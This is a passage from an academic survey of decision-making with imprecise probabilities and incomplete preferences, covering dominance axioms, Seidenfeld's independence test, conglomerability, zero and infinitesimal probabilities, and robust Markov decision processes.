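Economists have mostly used the strong product, though not under that name. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. They show that, given independence and continuity, a condition of partial completeness characterises the agents who have only one of the two. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow both at once. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, state the resulting rule for preferences in its product form:

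$$f \succ g \iff \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, u(f(\omega)) > \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, u(g(\omega)) \quad \text{for all } p \in \mathcal{M}_\Omega,\ u \in \mathcal{M}_X,$$

where $u(f(\omega))$ is the expected utility of the lottery that $f$ gives in state $\omega$. Each comparison uses one utility function for all states, and every utility function is paired with every probability distribution.

Zaffalon and Miranda trace this form to two of Galaabaatar and Karni's axioms. One is dominance, a version of the sure-thing principle. For an act $f$ and a state $\omega$, let $f^\omega$ be the act that gives in every state what $f$ gives in $\omega$. Under dominance, an agent who prefers $g$ to $f^\omega$ for every $\omega$ must also prefer $g$ to $f$.

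The marginal extension violates dominance, as an example shows in which the two prizes are replaced with 100 lottery tickets for the guitar and 100 for the bicycle. Let $f$ give her the guitar tickets on heads and the bicycle tickets on tails. Let $g$ do the reverse and add a bonus of 21 tickets of each kind, which is worth 21 in either state.

Compared with 100 guitar tickets outright, $g$ is better on tails by the bonus of 21. On heads, she has bicycle tickets instead of guitar tickets. These are worth at most 40 less to her, so with the bonus she loses at most 19. On average $g$ is better by at least 1, and the same holds against 100 bicycle tickets outright. By dominance, she should prefer $g$ to $f$. But in the marginal extension she may lose 19 on heads because the guitar is worth more there, and another 19 on tails because the bicycle is worth more there, so she doesn't prefer $g$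 to $f$. In the strong product these differences cancel, and $g$ is better than $f$ by exactly 21.

The second axiom rules out dependence between beliefs and tastes. It requires that an act's lower prevision in the joint model not exceed its lower prevision when any single utility function in $\mathcal{M}_X$ is used in every state. A committee of two can violate this requirement. One member gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the guitar a weight of 0.7, while the other gives heads 0.4 and the guitar 0.3. Both value the act "guitar on heads, bicycle on tails" at 0.54. But with the first member's probabilities and the second member's tastes, the act is worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. The committee's joint model excludes this combination, so its lower prevision for the act is 0.54, which violates the axiom.

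Zaffalon and Miranda prove that a model that satisfies dominance is at least as informative as the strong product of its marginals, and that a model satisfies the second axiom if and only if it is at most as informative as that product. A model therefore satisfies both axioms if and only if it is the strong product.

The table below compares four joint models for a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The guitar's weight is again between 0.3 and 0.7. The independent natural extension is the weakest model in which irrelevance holds in both directions. De Cooman and Miranda (2012) study it in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*.

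| Joint model | Lower prevision of "guitar on heads, bicycle on tails" | Dominance | Second axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal extension | 0.30 | no | yes |
| Independent natural extension | 0.40 | no | yes |
| Strong product | 0.46 | yes | yes |
| The committee | 0.54 | yes | no |

All four have the same marginals and are state independent by Zaffalon and Miranda's definition. They favour the marginal extension because irrelevance in the other direction would involve learning that a prize had occurred, which makes no sense. (If the coin is exactly fair, irrelevance in both directions already yields the strong product.)

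Zaffalon and Miranda's theorem also weakens the link between the strong product and the sensitivity-analysis reading. Statisticians had usually justified the strong product only by assuming a true but unknown model. The theorem describes it in behavioural terms, as the weakest model that satisfies the sure-thing principle. Someone who thinks of the set as a record of choices can therefore adopt the strong product, provided she accepts dominance.

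Karni and Vierø propose a test that gives one reason to accept it. They compare a bet on an event with a lottery for the same stakes, and measure how imprecise an agent's beliefs about the event are by the range of winning probabilities for which she can't rank the two. They prove that for preferences of the product form, this range is her interval of probabilities for the event, whatever her tastes, so for a fair coin it is a single point.

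Suppose we apply the test to an agent with the marginal extension, with the guitar as the stake. A bet on heads is worth $0.5w_H$, where $w_H$ is the guitar's weight on heads. A lottery that gives her the guitar with probability $r$ is worth $r(0.5w_H + 0.5w_T)$, where $w_T$ is its weight on tails. She can't rank the two for any $r$ between 0.3 and 0.7. She therefore bets like someone who is unsure that the coin is fair, even though she is certain of it, and an observer could not separate her beliefs from her tastes.

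### Paying for an irrelevant coin

Teddy Seidenfeld suggested a different test of independence. De Bock and de Cooman's *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) illustrates it with a patient in Brussels who needs one of two treatments. The weather at the South Pole is unrelated to her illness, so it would be unreasonable to pay to learn that weather and choose the treatment based on it. In general, if $E$ is irrelevant to what two options are worth, an agent who can have either should never pay to receive one if $E$ occurs and the other if it doesn't.

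Their test concerns beliefs, but in a joint model one can also apply it to tastes. Let the agent choose between the guitar, the bicycle, and paying a fee to let the fair coin decide. With the strong product, she fails the test under Gamma-maximin. Each prize has a lower prevision of 0.3 and letting the coin decide is worth 0.5, so she will pay any fee below 0.2. She passes under E-admissibility, because for every $w$ one of the prizes is worth at least 0.5, and letting the coin decide is worth less than that after the fee.

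With the marginal extension, the results for Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility are reversed. Gamma-maximin passes because the coin's choice also has a lower prevision of 0.3. E-admissibility permits her to pay up to 0.2, because the guitar may have weight 0.7 on heads and 0.3 on tails. The coin's choice is then worth 0.7 and each prize outright 0.5. Maximality permits her to pay in both models.

De Bock and de Cooman find that Seidenfeld's requirement has very strong consequences, and they suggest that one might use it to argue for E-admissibility. The requirement seems right for the patient, but less obviously right for someone who wants to hedge against her own uncertain tastes, since Gamma-maximin is meant to favor hedging and tossing a coin is an easy way to hedge.

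Seidenfeld originally objected to the assumption that credal sets are convex, and the committee of two shows why. Neither member would pay to let the coin decide, because one values the guitar at 0.7, the other values the bicycle at 0.7, and both value the coin's choice at 0.54. But a convex set also contains the average of their joint functions. Under this average, the guitar is worth 0.54 if the coin lands heads and 0.46 if it lands tails, so its value depends on the coin, although it didn't for either member. Each prize outright is worth 0.5 and the coin's choice is still worth 0.54, so a committee that uses E-admissibility with the convex set may pay up to 0.04 for the toss.

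Convexity doesn't cause this problem if the coin has a single known probability, because the average of two functions with constant tastes then also has constant tastes. But when beliefs and tastes are both imprecise, someone who insists that tastes are the same in every state has a good reason to exclude the averages.

### Later work on incomplete tastes

Borie's *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom* derives sets of probabilities and utilities in a setting that is more flexible about the possible outcomes. *Optimal Consumption--Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) studies an investor whose set of utility functions can change with time and chance. She can't compare two bundles of goods when the functions in her current set rank them differently. She may then change her plans because the set has changed, much as Strotz's consumer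 changed hers because her tastes had changed, even if she handles each set perfectly consistently.

Some researchers want an agent to have incomplete tastes. The forum post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses a proposal for agents that can be shut down. Such an agent would have no preference between outcomes that differ in when it is shut down, and wouldn't mind shifting probability from one to another. The proposal relies on gaps in the agent's preferences rather than indifference, because the gaps survive small improvements to an option, as does the walker's gap between taking the waterproof and leaving it.

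All the joint models in this section still assume independence, so they exclude the usual Allais choices. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, trace the problem to the linear scale on which these models measure rewards. On that scale, an agent who accepts two gambles must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. Miranda and Zaffalon replace this requirement with a general rule for deriving what else she must accept from the gambles she has already accepted. The rule need only keep every gamble she started with, lose none of the derived gambles when the starting set grows, and add nothing new when applied a second time.

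The new theory allows the Allais choices, and its gambles pay money instead of lottery tickets. But in general it no longer separates uncertainty from value, so it may not have a set of utilities to combine with a set of probabilities.

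## Infinite possibilities and events of probability zero

Almost all the trees so far have had finitely many branches, each with a positive probability. Without these two restrictions, an agent's later choice can conflict with its plan even if it has a single probability distribution and a single utility function.

### Adding up acceptable gambles

Both problems are easiest to see in a model that starts from the gambles an agent would accept, an approach that Peter Williams developed in 1975. Her beliefs are then a set $\mathcal{R}$ of acceptable, or "desirable", gambles. Zaffalon and Miranda call the set coherent if it meets four conditions:

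- She accepts every gamble that cannot lose and might gain.
- The gamble that always pays zero is not in the set.
- If she accepts $X$, she accepts any positive multiple of it.
- If she accepts $X$ and $Y$, she accepts $X + Y$.

The lower prevision of $X$ is the highest price $\mu$ up to which she accepts $X - \mu$.

Now let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be the possible results of a first stage, which form a partition. Write $S_iX$ for the gamble that pays $X$ if $S_i$ occurs and nothing otherwise. Accepting $S_iX$ means agreeing now to a deal that lapses unless $S_i$ occurs. The set is conglomerable for this partition if

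$$S_iX \in \mathcal{R} \cup \{0\} \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; X \in \mathcal{R} \cup \{0\}.$$

So if she finds a gamble $X$ acceptable given each possible result, she finds it acceptable outright. With finitely many results, this follows from the fourth condition, because $X$ is the sum $S_1X + \dots + S_nX$. With infinitely many, adding finitely many of these terms does not give $X$, so conglomerability has to be a separate axiom.

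### Numbers chosen at random

De Finetti discovered in 1930 that a seemingly reasonable agent can violate this condition. Suppose someone picks a positive integer at random, with every number equally likely. Each number must then have probability zero, since otherwise the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than one. Standard probability theory rules this out through countable additivity, which requires the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events $S_1, S_2, \dots$ to add up to the probability that one of them occurs. De Finetti required additivity only for finitely many events, which allows such a choice.

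*Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2009) retells de Finetti's example, in which an unknown integer is odd with probability 1/2. The integers are divided into the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd member and two even ones. Whichever group the agent learns the number is in, the probability that it is odd becomes 1/3. If each group instead had $h$ odd and $k$ even numbers, the probability would become $h/(h+k)$.

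With two random integers, the conflict is as large as possible. If the first is 7, only seven values of the second are not larger, and together they have probability zero. So given any first number, the second is larger with probability 1. By the same reasoning, given any second number, the probability that it is larger is 0.

In these examples the agent conditions on events of probability zero, but the same trouble can arise when the events have positive probability. *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability* (Berti, Miranda and Rigo, 2017) presents a version of the pair, due to Paul Lévy, in which every value of either number has positive probability. We can build one with a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first number is 1, 2, 3, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and the second is a uniformly random integer. If it lands tails, the two numbers swap roles. The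 agent doesn't see the coin.

By symmetry, the second number is larger with probability 1/2. Suppose she learns that the first number is 7. A uniform draw yields 7 with probability zero, so the coin must have landed heads, and the second number is larger with probability 1. She reaches the same conclusion whatever the first number is, and in this case the conclusion follows from Bayes' rule.

Offer her a bet that wins 1 if the second number is larger and loses 2 otherwise. It has an expected value of −0.5, so she refuses it in advance. Once she knows the first number, the bet has an expected value of 1, so she accepts it at every node she could reach. If she can plan a separate answer for each first number, her plans compare as follows:

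| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the first number is | 0 |
| Accept only if the first number is 1 | 0.25 |
| Accept only if it is at most 2 | 0.375 |
| Accept only if it is at most 10 | about 0.4995 |
| Accept whatever the first number is | −0.5 |

Accepting at one more node always improves the plan, but accepting at all of them is worse than accepting at none, so no plan is best. The probabilities of the individual first numbers add up to only 1/2. The other 1/2 is the probability of tails, which isn't assigned to any particular number, so an agent who checks the nodes one at a time leaves out the case in which the bet loses.

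Good's theorem on free information fails for her as well. If she must decide on the bet before she hears anything, she refuses and gets 0. If she hears the first number, she accepts and her plan is worth −0.5, so she would pay any fee below 0.5 not to hear it.

She can also be exploited. If she holds a ticket that pays 1 if the second number is larger, she will sell it for 0.6, because it is worth 0.5 to her, and buy it back for 0.9 after learning the first number. She loses 0.3 whatever the numbers are. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the general result that an agent who violates conglomerability for some partition is open to a sure loss from a countable collection of bets.

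### De Finetti and Walley

De Finetti didn't think this was a reason to require conglomerability. His test of coherence rules out a sure loss from any finite number of bets, but agreeing in advance to buy back the ticket means making infinitely many deals, one for each first number. Pelessoni and Vicig show how an agent with de Finetti's odd-number probabilities passes the test. Any finite collection of bets involves only finitely many groups. Both odd and even numbers remain outside those groups, and for them only her unconditional bet on "odd" counts. That bet wins on one kind and loses on the other, so she can't be certain to lose.

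According to *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012), de Finetti insisted that anyone who ascribes a property to probability should prove it, and countable additivity doesn't follow from his principle of coherence. Savage agreed. *On rereading Savage* (2021) quotes him as saying that he knew of no argument for requiring countable additivity and that many people find uniform probabilities on the integers natural.

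Peter Walley, by contrast, thought that an agent should accept an infinite sum of acceptable gambles if each gamble belongs to a different cell of a partition, though she needn't accept every infinite sum. Only one of the gambles in such a partition can take effect, so she never has to settle infinitely many. *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral-statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (2023) reports that he went on to argue for full conglomerability, which applies to every partition.

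A single distribution is conglomerable for every countable partition only if it is countably additive. Any finitely additive distribution is a weighted average of a countably additive one and a "purely" finitely additive one. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the latter. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved that $\alpha$ also measures how badly conglomerability can fail, since it is the supremum, over all events and countable partitions, of the amount by which an event's probability exceeds all its conditional probabilities. If $\alpha$ is positive, conglomerability therefore fails for some countable partition. De Finetti had long maintained that countable additivity and full conglomerability amount to much the same thing, so in rejecting countable additivity he had to reject full conglomerability too.

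Pelessoni and Vicig side with him because they find some non-conglomerable probabilities quite natural. That seems a fair defence of the odd-number example as a description of someone's beliefs at one moment, but it is a weaker defence of the agent with the ticket, who loses through two trades made at different times.

### Committing to later behaviour

In *Probability and time*, Zaffalon and Miranda (2013) consider an agent who settles now what she will accept later. Her conditional beliefs are the deals she would accept today that lapse unless $S_i$ occurs. These beliefs needn't determine her behaviour after $S_i$ has occurred. But if she uses them to fix that behaviour, her present and future choices can contradict each other unless her beliefs are conglomerable, even though she formed all of them at the same time. Zaffalon and Miranda conclude that rationality requires an agent who makes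 this commitment to have conglomerable beliefs.

Because the conclusion is conditional, it is more persuasive than a general demand for conglomerability. An agent who treats her conditional probabilities only as prices for deals made today can follow de Finetti. An agent who solves a decision tree can't easily do so, because she uses the same probabilities to predict what she will choose at later nodes. The argument also concerns only the partition she will learn about. *Conglomerable coherence*, also by Miranda and Zaffalon, describes full conglomerability as more questionable.

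Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, object that people seldom fix their future beliefs in advance, and that the beliefs they later hold rarely match the deals they once accepted conditionally. They instead use Goldstein's principle that if an agent is certain now that she will not prefer $Y$ to $X$ at some later time, she should not strictly prefer $Y$ to $X$ now. The principle doesn't require her to update by Bayes' rule. But the agent with the two integers violates it if she knows she will update that way, because she now prefers to refuse the bet although she is certain that she will later prefer to accept it.

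### What the marginal extension adds

In finite problems, the lower prevision of a gamble is never below its nested value. For infinite partitions that inequality is no longer automatic. Berti and colleagues show that it is equivalent to Walley's version of conglomerability for lower previsions:

$$\underline{P}(X) \ge \underline{P}\big(\underline{P}(X \mid \mathcal{S})\big) \quad \text{for every gamble } X.$$

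Dynamic consistency also requires the reverse inequality. The ticket violates the condition above because it is worth 0.5 at the start and 1 after every first number.

The marginal extension is conglomerable by construction. It includes every gamble that is acceptable after each first-stage result, and with infinitely many results such a gamble is an infinite sum of deals. Zaffalon and Miranda show that it is the smallest coherent and conglomerable set that contains the given marginal and conditional beliefs. If we apply it to the two integers, with the first number revealed first, it gives probability 1 from the outset that the second number is larger. The agent then accepts the bet both before and after she learns the first number. But this model differs from her original distribution, which was therefore not dynamically consistent. If she learns the second number first, the same procedure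 gives probability 0 that the second number is larger.

For other kinds of assessment, finding the smallest conglomerable model can be hard, and sometimes there is none. Miranda and Zaffalon also show that Walley's coherence condition doesn't capture everything that conglomerability implies, but they prove that it does when the partitions become finer and finer. Decision trees with a fixed order of learning have such partitions, since each stage only adds detail to what the agent already knows.

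A credal set can be conglomerable even if none of its members is. In an example of Walley's that Berti and colleagues describe, two committee members consider a non-zero integer, and both think it equally likely to be positive or negative. The first thinks that positive numbers have probabilities that shrink as the numbers grow, while negative numbers are uniformly distributed. The second thinks the reverse, with a different rate of shrinking. When they learn the number's size but not its sign, the first becomes certain that it is positive and the second that it is negative. Each member violates conglomerability, and so does every average of the two. But the committee's probability for "positive" dilates from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, so it no longer accepts any bet on the sign that could lose, and its later behaviour can't contradict its earlier refusals. It is odd for a rational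 set to contain only irrational members if the set is read as a list of candidates for a true distribution, but not if it is read as a description of the committee's betting behaviour.

### When the joint model is silent

Even a finite tree causes trouble if it has a branch whose lower probability is zero. Bayes' rule can't be applied to a distribution that gives the observed event $A$ probability zero, and one such distribution in the set is enough to change the result. The standard rule for lower previsions, which Zaffalon and Miranda call the conditional natural extension, is

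$$\underline{P}(X \mid A) = \begin{cases} \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} E_p(X \mid A) & \text{if } \underline{P}(A) > 0, \\ \inf_{\omega \in A} X(\omega) & \text{if } \underline{P}(A) = 0. \end{cases}$$

In the second case the conditional model is vacuous, meaning that the agent assumes nothing about $X$ beyond the range of values it can take in $A$.

Suppose the walker's newspaper may print a storm warning. She puts the probability $w$ of a warning anywhere between 0 and 0.1, and thinks that a storm follows a warning with probability 0.9. Without a warning, she receives 5. After a warning, she chooses between a sure 3 and a bet that pays 10 if a storm comes and nothing otherwise. The plan to bet has expected value $5 + 4w$ and the plan to take the sure amount has expected value $5 - 2w$, so their lower previsions are 5 and 4.8. Under Gamma-maximin she plans to bet. But the lower probability of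 a warning is zero, so after a warning the bet has a lower prevision of 0, and she takes the sure 3. Yet under every distribution with $w > 0$, the bet's expected value after a warning is 9.

If she receives 1 instead of 5 without a warning, both plans have a lower prevision of 1, so the joint model doesn't even determine which plan she should choose. The generalised Bayes rule doesn't determine a unique price either. The deal "buy the bet for $c$ if there is a warning" has an expected value of $w(9 - c)$, whose minimum is zero for every $c$ from 0 to 9, so all these prices satisfy the rule. The formula selects the lowest, 0. Walley also considered a less cautious rule, regular extension, which conditions only the distributions that give $A$ a positive probability and would select 9. But if $w$ is exactly zero, no such distribution exists, and any price from 0 to 10 fits the joint model.

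When the first stage is a measurement on a continuous scale, every exact reading typically has probability zero. For example, if two independent quantities each have a standard normal distribution, the second is positive with probability 1/2, and it would be natural to keep that probability after learning the first. But the formula gives a vacuous model after every reading, so a bet that the second is positive has a nested value of 0 rather than 1/2. The joint model is therefore not the marginal extension of its parts.

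Such a model still passes Walley's test of conglomerability, as does any model in which every cell has lower probability zero. This is because a vacuous conditional model doesn't commit the agent to anything that could conflict with her earlier choices. Even de Finetti's odd-number distribution passes, and the conflict appears only when one adds the natural judgement that, within each group, an odd number has probability 1/3. For this reason Berti and colleagues recommend applying conglomerability to sets of acceptable gambles instead of lower previsions.

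### Gambles on the border

A set of acceptable gambles can contain the judgements that a lower prevision omits. To condition on $A$, the agent keeps the gambles in $\mathcal{R}$ that pay zero outside $A$. Her conditional lower prevision is then

$$\underline{P}(X \mid A) = \sup\{\mu : A(X - \mu) \in \mathcal{R}\},$$

which involves no division by the probability of $A$.

More than one set of gambles can yield the same unconditional lower prevision. The smallest contains the gambles that can't lose and might gain, and those whose lower prevision is positive. When $w = 0$, a deal that depends on a warning has an expected value of zero, so a walker who uses this set accepts it only if it can't lose. This gives the vacuous formula.

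She can also use a larger set that includes every deal that lapses if there is no warning and has a positive expected value when the probability of a storm is 0.9. The deals this adds have a lower prevision of zero, so they lie on the border of the smaller set, and none of her unconditional prices change. But after a warning she now values the bet at 9 and takes it, as planned. The new set also breaks the tie in the version where she receives 1 if there is no warning. Switching from the sure 3 to the bet changes nothing if there is no warning. After a warning, the switch gains 7 if there is a storm and loses 3 if there isn't, which gives it an expected value of 6, so she accepts it in advance.

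One could achieve this by listing the conditional lower previsions separately from the unconditional one. Zaffalon and Miranda cite Walley's result that whenever such a pair is coherent in his sense, some set of acceptable gambles yields both. But sets of gambles can express more than any list of probabilities. In one of Zaffalon and Miranda's examples, two people think a coin is fair. One accepts a gamble only if its payoffs for heads and tails add up to more than zero. The other also accepts losing 1 on heads in order to win 1 on tails. The two accept different gambles even though all their probabilities, conditional and unconditional, agree.

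The border also bears on an old dispute about zero probabilities. Abner Shimony noticed that an agent who goes only by expected value might turn down a gamble that can't lose but gains only in an event of probability zero. He and others therefore wanted every possible event to have positive probability. This is impossible with real-valued probabilities when the possibilities form a continuum, since at most countably many disjoint events can have positive probability. The first condition on $\mathcal{R}$ requires the agent to accept such gambles anyway, so her model can include zero probabilities without this problem.

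### Infinitesimal probabilities

Hammond's 1988 theorem excluded branches of probability zero. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond considers the exclusion excusable for a single agent but not in games. To check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, one has to ask how the players would respond to a move that has probability zero in equilibrium.

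His solution is to replace zero with an infinitesimal $\varepsilon$, a positive quantity so small that $n\varepsilon < 1$ for every whole number $n$. Such numbers are "non-Archimedean", since in an Archimedean system enough copies of any positive number add up to more than one. Hammond's probabilities are ratios of polynomials in $\varepsilon$ with non-negative coefficients. For a walker who would otherwise give a warning probability zero, we could set

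$$p(\text{no warning}) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad p(\text{warning, storm}) = \frac{0.9\,\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad p(\text{warning, no storm}) = \frac{0.1\,\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Bayes' rule now applies to every event, and the probability of a storm after a warning is 0.9. If her utility is 5 when there is no warning, the plan to bet has an expected utility of $(5 + 9\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, and the plan to take the sure amount has $(5 + 3\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$. The difference is infinitesimal but positive, so she plans to bet if there is a warning, and she does bet when one comes.

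Hammond keeps his earlier axioms but requires continuity only for ordinary probabilities. He adds a refinement axiom, under which infinitesimal changes to a tree may break ties but never permit a move that the agent would reject in the ordinary tree. Without this axiom, she could treat an infinitesimal $\varepsilon$ as if it were, say, 0.1. Hammond proves that under his axioms she must rank lotteries lexicographically. She first compares ordinary expected utilities, then the terms in $\varepsilon$ if these tie, then those in $\varepsilon^2$, and so on, with the same utility function at every level.

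A list of conditional probabilities for every event, including those of probability zero, can't fully replace infinitesimals because, as Hammond explains, it loses information about independent events. Suppose two independent surprises are each infinitely unlikely, and the agent learns that exactly one of them occurred. Their separate conditional probabilities don't determine which one is more likely to have occurred. If the first has infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$ and the second $\varepsilon^2$, the first is more likely.

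Infinitesimal probabilities require the agent to be very precise about events she regards as practically impossible. Hammond shows that she must distinguish $\varepsilon$ from $2\varepsilon$, because treating different infinitesimals as equivalent would make all lotteries equally good. This is awkward for anyone who adopted sets of probabilities because ordinary numbers were already too precise, and a set of acceptable gambles doesn't require this precision. Hammond's trees are finite, so his theorem doesn't address conglomerability. He also notes that countably additive infinitesimal probabilities would need a larger number system.

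## Step-by-step evaluation over many stages

Even a finite tree can be too large for an agent to compare all her plans. If she makes a choice in each of twenty periods and learns one of two things after each, a plan has to cover more than a million possible histories. With a rectangular set, she can avoid comparing them all by computing the worst case one stage at a time. This method also works for problems with no last stage.

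### The robust Bellman equation

The usual model for long problems is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the agent's current situation and her action. In this literature, a "state" is a situation that she can observe, such as whether her machine is working. In each period she observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$. She then moves to a state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s,a,s')$ and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. She discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per period. If she knows the transition probabilities, the value $v(s)$ of being in state $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

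$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

Now suppose she knows only that the transition probabilities for each state and action lie in some set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. Satia and Lave studied such problems as early as 1973. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out the standard solution in 2005, which replaces the expected value with a lower prevision:

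$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

This is Epstein and Schneider's recursion with a choice added in every period. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also makes this connection.

For example, suppose the agent owns a machine that she can run hard or gently. If it breaks down, she spends the next period repairing it at a cost of 10, and then it works again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always running it the same way is worth the following to her, starting from a working machine:

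| Action | Earnings per period | Probability of a breakdown | Value at the midpoint | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run hard | 10 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 69.5 | 57.5 |
| Run gently | 8 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 68.6 | 65.1 |

If she took the midpoint of each range as the true probability, she would run the machine hard, but under Gamma-maximin she should run it gently.

To solve the equation, she can start by substituting zero for the value of both states on the right-hand side. This gives 10 for a working machine, which she runs hard, and −10 for a broken one, which are the correct values if only one period is left. When she substitutes these values, running hard is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 13.6 and running gently is worth 8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 15.2, so she runs the machine gently with two periods left. Further rounds move the values towards 65.1 for a working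 machine and 48.6 for a broken one.

Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, whatever the first guess. In this example, less than 0.003 per cent of the original error remains after 100 rounds. The resulting plan is best from every state the agent might be in, so she never has a reason to abandon it.

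### When the best plan must randomise

The robust equation above assumes that the set is rectangular by state and action, meaning that any transition probabilities allowed for one state-action pair can occur together with any allowed for another. Rectangularity by state is a weaker condition. It lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not the probabilities for different states.

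We can describe one of Grand-Clément's examples as a fork in the road. The left road leads to a good place with probability $p$ and the right road with probability $1-p$; otherwise, each leads to a bad place. The agent gets a reward of 1 in the good place and 0 in the bad one, and returns to the fork from either. She knows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 1.

If she always goes left or always goes right, she may never reach the good place. If she tosses a fair coin each time, she reaches it with probability 1/2 whatever $p$ is. Her best plan therefore has to randomise, and the equation has to include the probability $x(a)$ with which she picks each action:

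$$v(s) = \max_{x} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a x(a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

If the two roads were unrelated, both might always lead to the bad place, and tossing a coin would not help. In general, when the set is rectangular by state and action, the worst case for a random choice is the average of the worst cases for the actions. This average can't exceed the best of these worst cases, so the agent never needs to randomise. When the set is rectangular only by state, the optimal probabilities can be irrational. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the agent must pick one action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73.

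We can also describe the two conditions using an imaginary opponent, like the bookie in Grünwald and Halpern's games. Randomising doesn't help the decision maker if the opponent picks the transition probabilities after seeing her action, but it can help if he has to pick them knowing only the state. Even then, as with the guitar and the bicycle, she has to abide by the result of the toss, because otherwise she would want to toss again.

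### Fixed and changing worst cases

Whether the agent at the fork can learn from experience depends on whether $p$ is the same on every visit. If $p$ is always 0 or always 1, she can toss a coin on her first visit, see where the road leads, and take the good road from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this guarantees her an expected total of about 4.29, while the best plan that ignores the past guarantees only 2.37. But if $p$ may switch between 0 and 1 from one visit to the next, she learns nothing from past visits and can guarantee at most 2.37.

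If $p$ is constant but may be any number from 0 to 1, the best guarantee is again 2.37, because $p$ might be 1/2, in which case both roads are equally good and there is nothing to learn. Convexity of the transition probabilities is therefore a substantive assumption. An agent who averages the two joint distributions for $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ still expects to find out which is right, but one who averages the transition probabilities gets $p = 1/2$ on every visit.

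Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a problem static if the transition probabilities are fixed before the process starts, and dynamic if an opponent picks them along the way. Grand-Clément proves that the two problems have the same value when the set of transition probabilities is closed, convex and rectangular by state, provided the opponent sees the current state but not the current action. Some plan that depends only on the current state achieves this value in both.

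Without rectangularity, the two values can differ. An opponent who picks again in every state can use any combination of the parts, so the agent effectively faces the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. The robust Bellman equation gives the value for this larger set, which may be too low if the transition probabilities are fixed. Grand-Clément shows that the equation is correct for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting point only if the convex hull of the original set is rectangular by state.

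When two states share an unknown parameter, the conflict between plan and later choice returns. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either of two rooms. In the first, she wins 1 with probability $1-p$. In the second, she may accept or refuse a bet that wins 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise. The unknown $p$ is the same in both rooms. Before she knows which room she will be in, her best plan is to accept the bet with probability 1/2, which guarantees an expected gain of

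$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

If she is in the second room, the bet has a lower prevision of −1, so she refuses it. Grand-Clément uses this example to show that no plan is best both for an agent who is sure to start in the second room and for one who is equally likely to start in either room.

The same distinction applies to processes without choices. An imprecise Markov chain moves from state to state with probabilities known only to lie in sets. Gert de Cooman and Filip Hermans showed in 2008 that if every node of a probability tree has its own set of distributions, one can find the lower previsions for the whole tree by nesting those of the nodes. This requires that each step's distribution can vary freely within its set.

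As with Epstein and Schneider's steps up and down, the nested value can be wrong if there is just one unknown chain, and the error can be large. In an example of Grand-Clément's, a system starts in state A. In every period it goes to A with probability $\lambda$ and to B otherwise, from either state. It pays 1 whenever it stays where it is. If $\lambda$ may change from period to period, the system might alternate between A and B forever, so the nested value is 0. If $\lambda$ is constant, the system stays put in each period after the first with probability $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which is at least 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the lowest possible expected total is then about 4.99.

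### Hard problems without rectangularity

If an agent knows that her transition probabilities are fixed and linked, using this information can make her problem very hard to solve. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of one given plan is NP-hard. A fast method for all such problems would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

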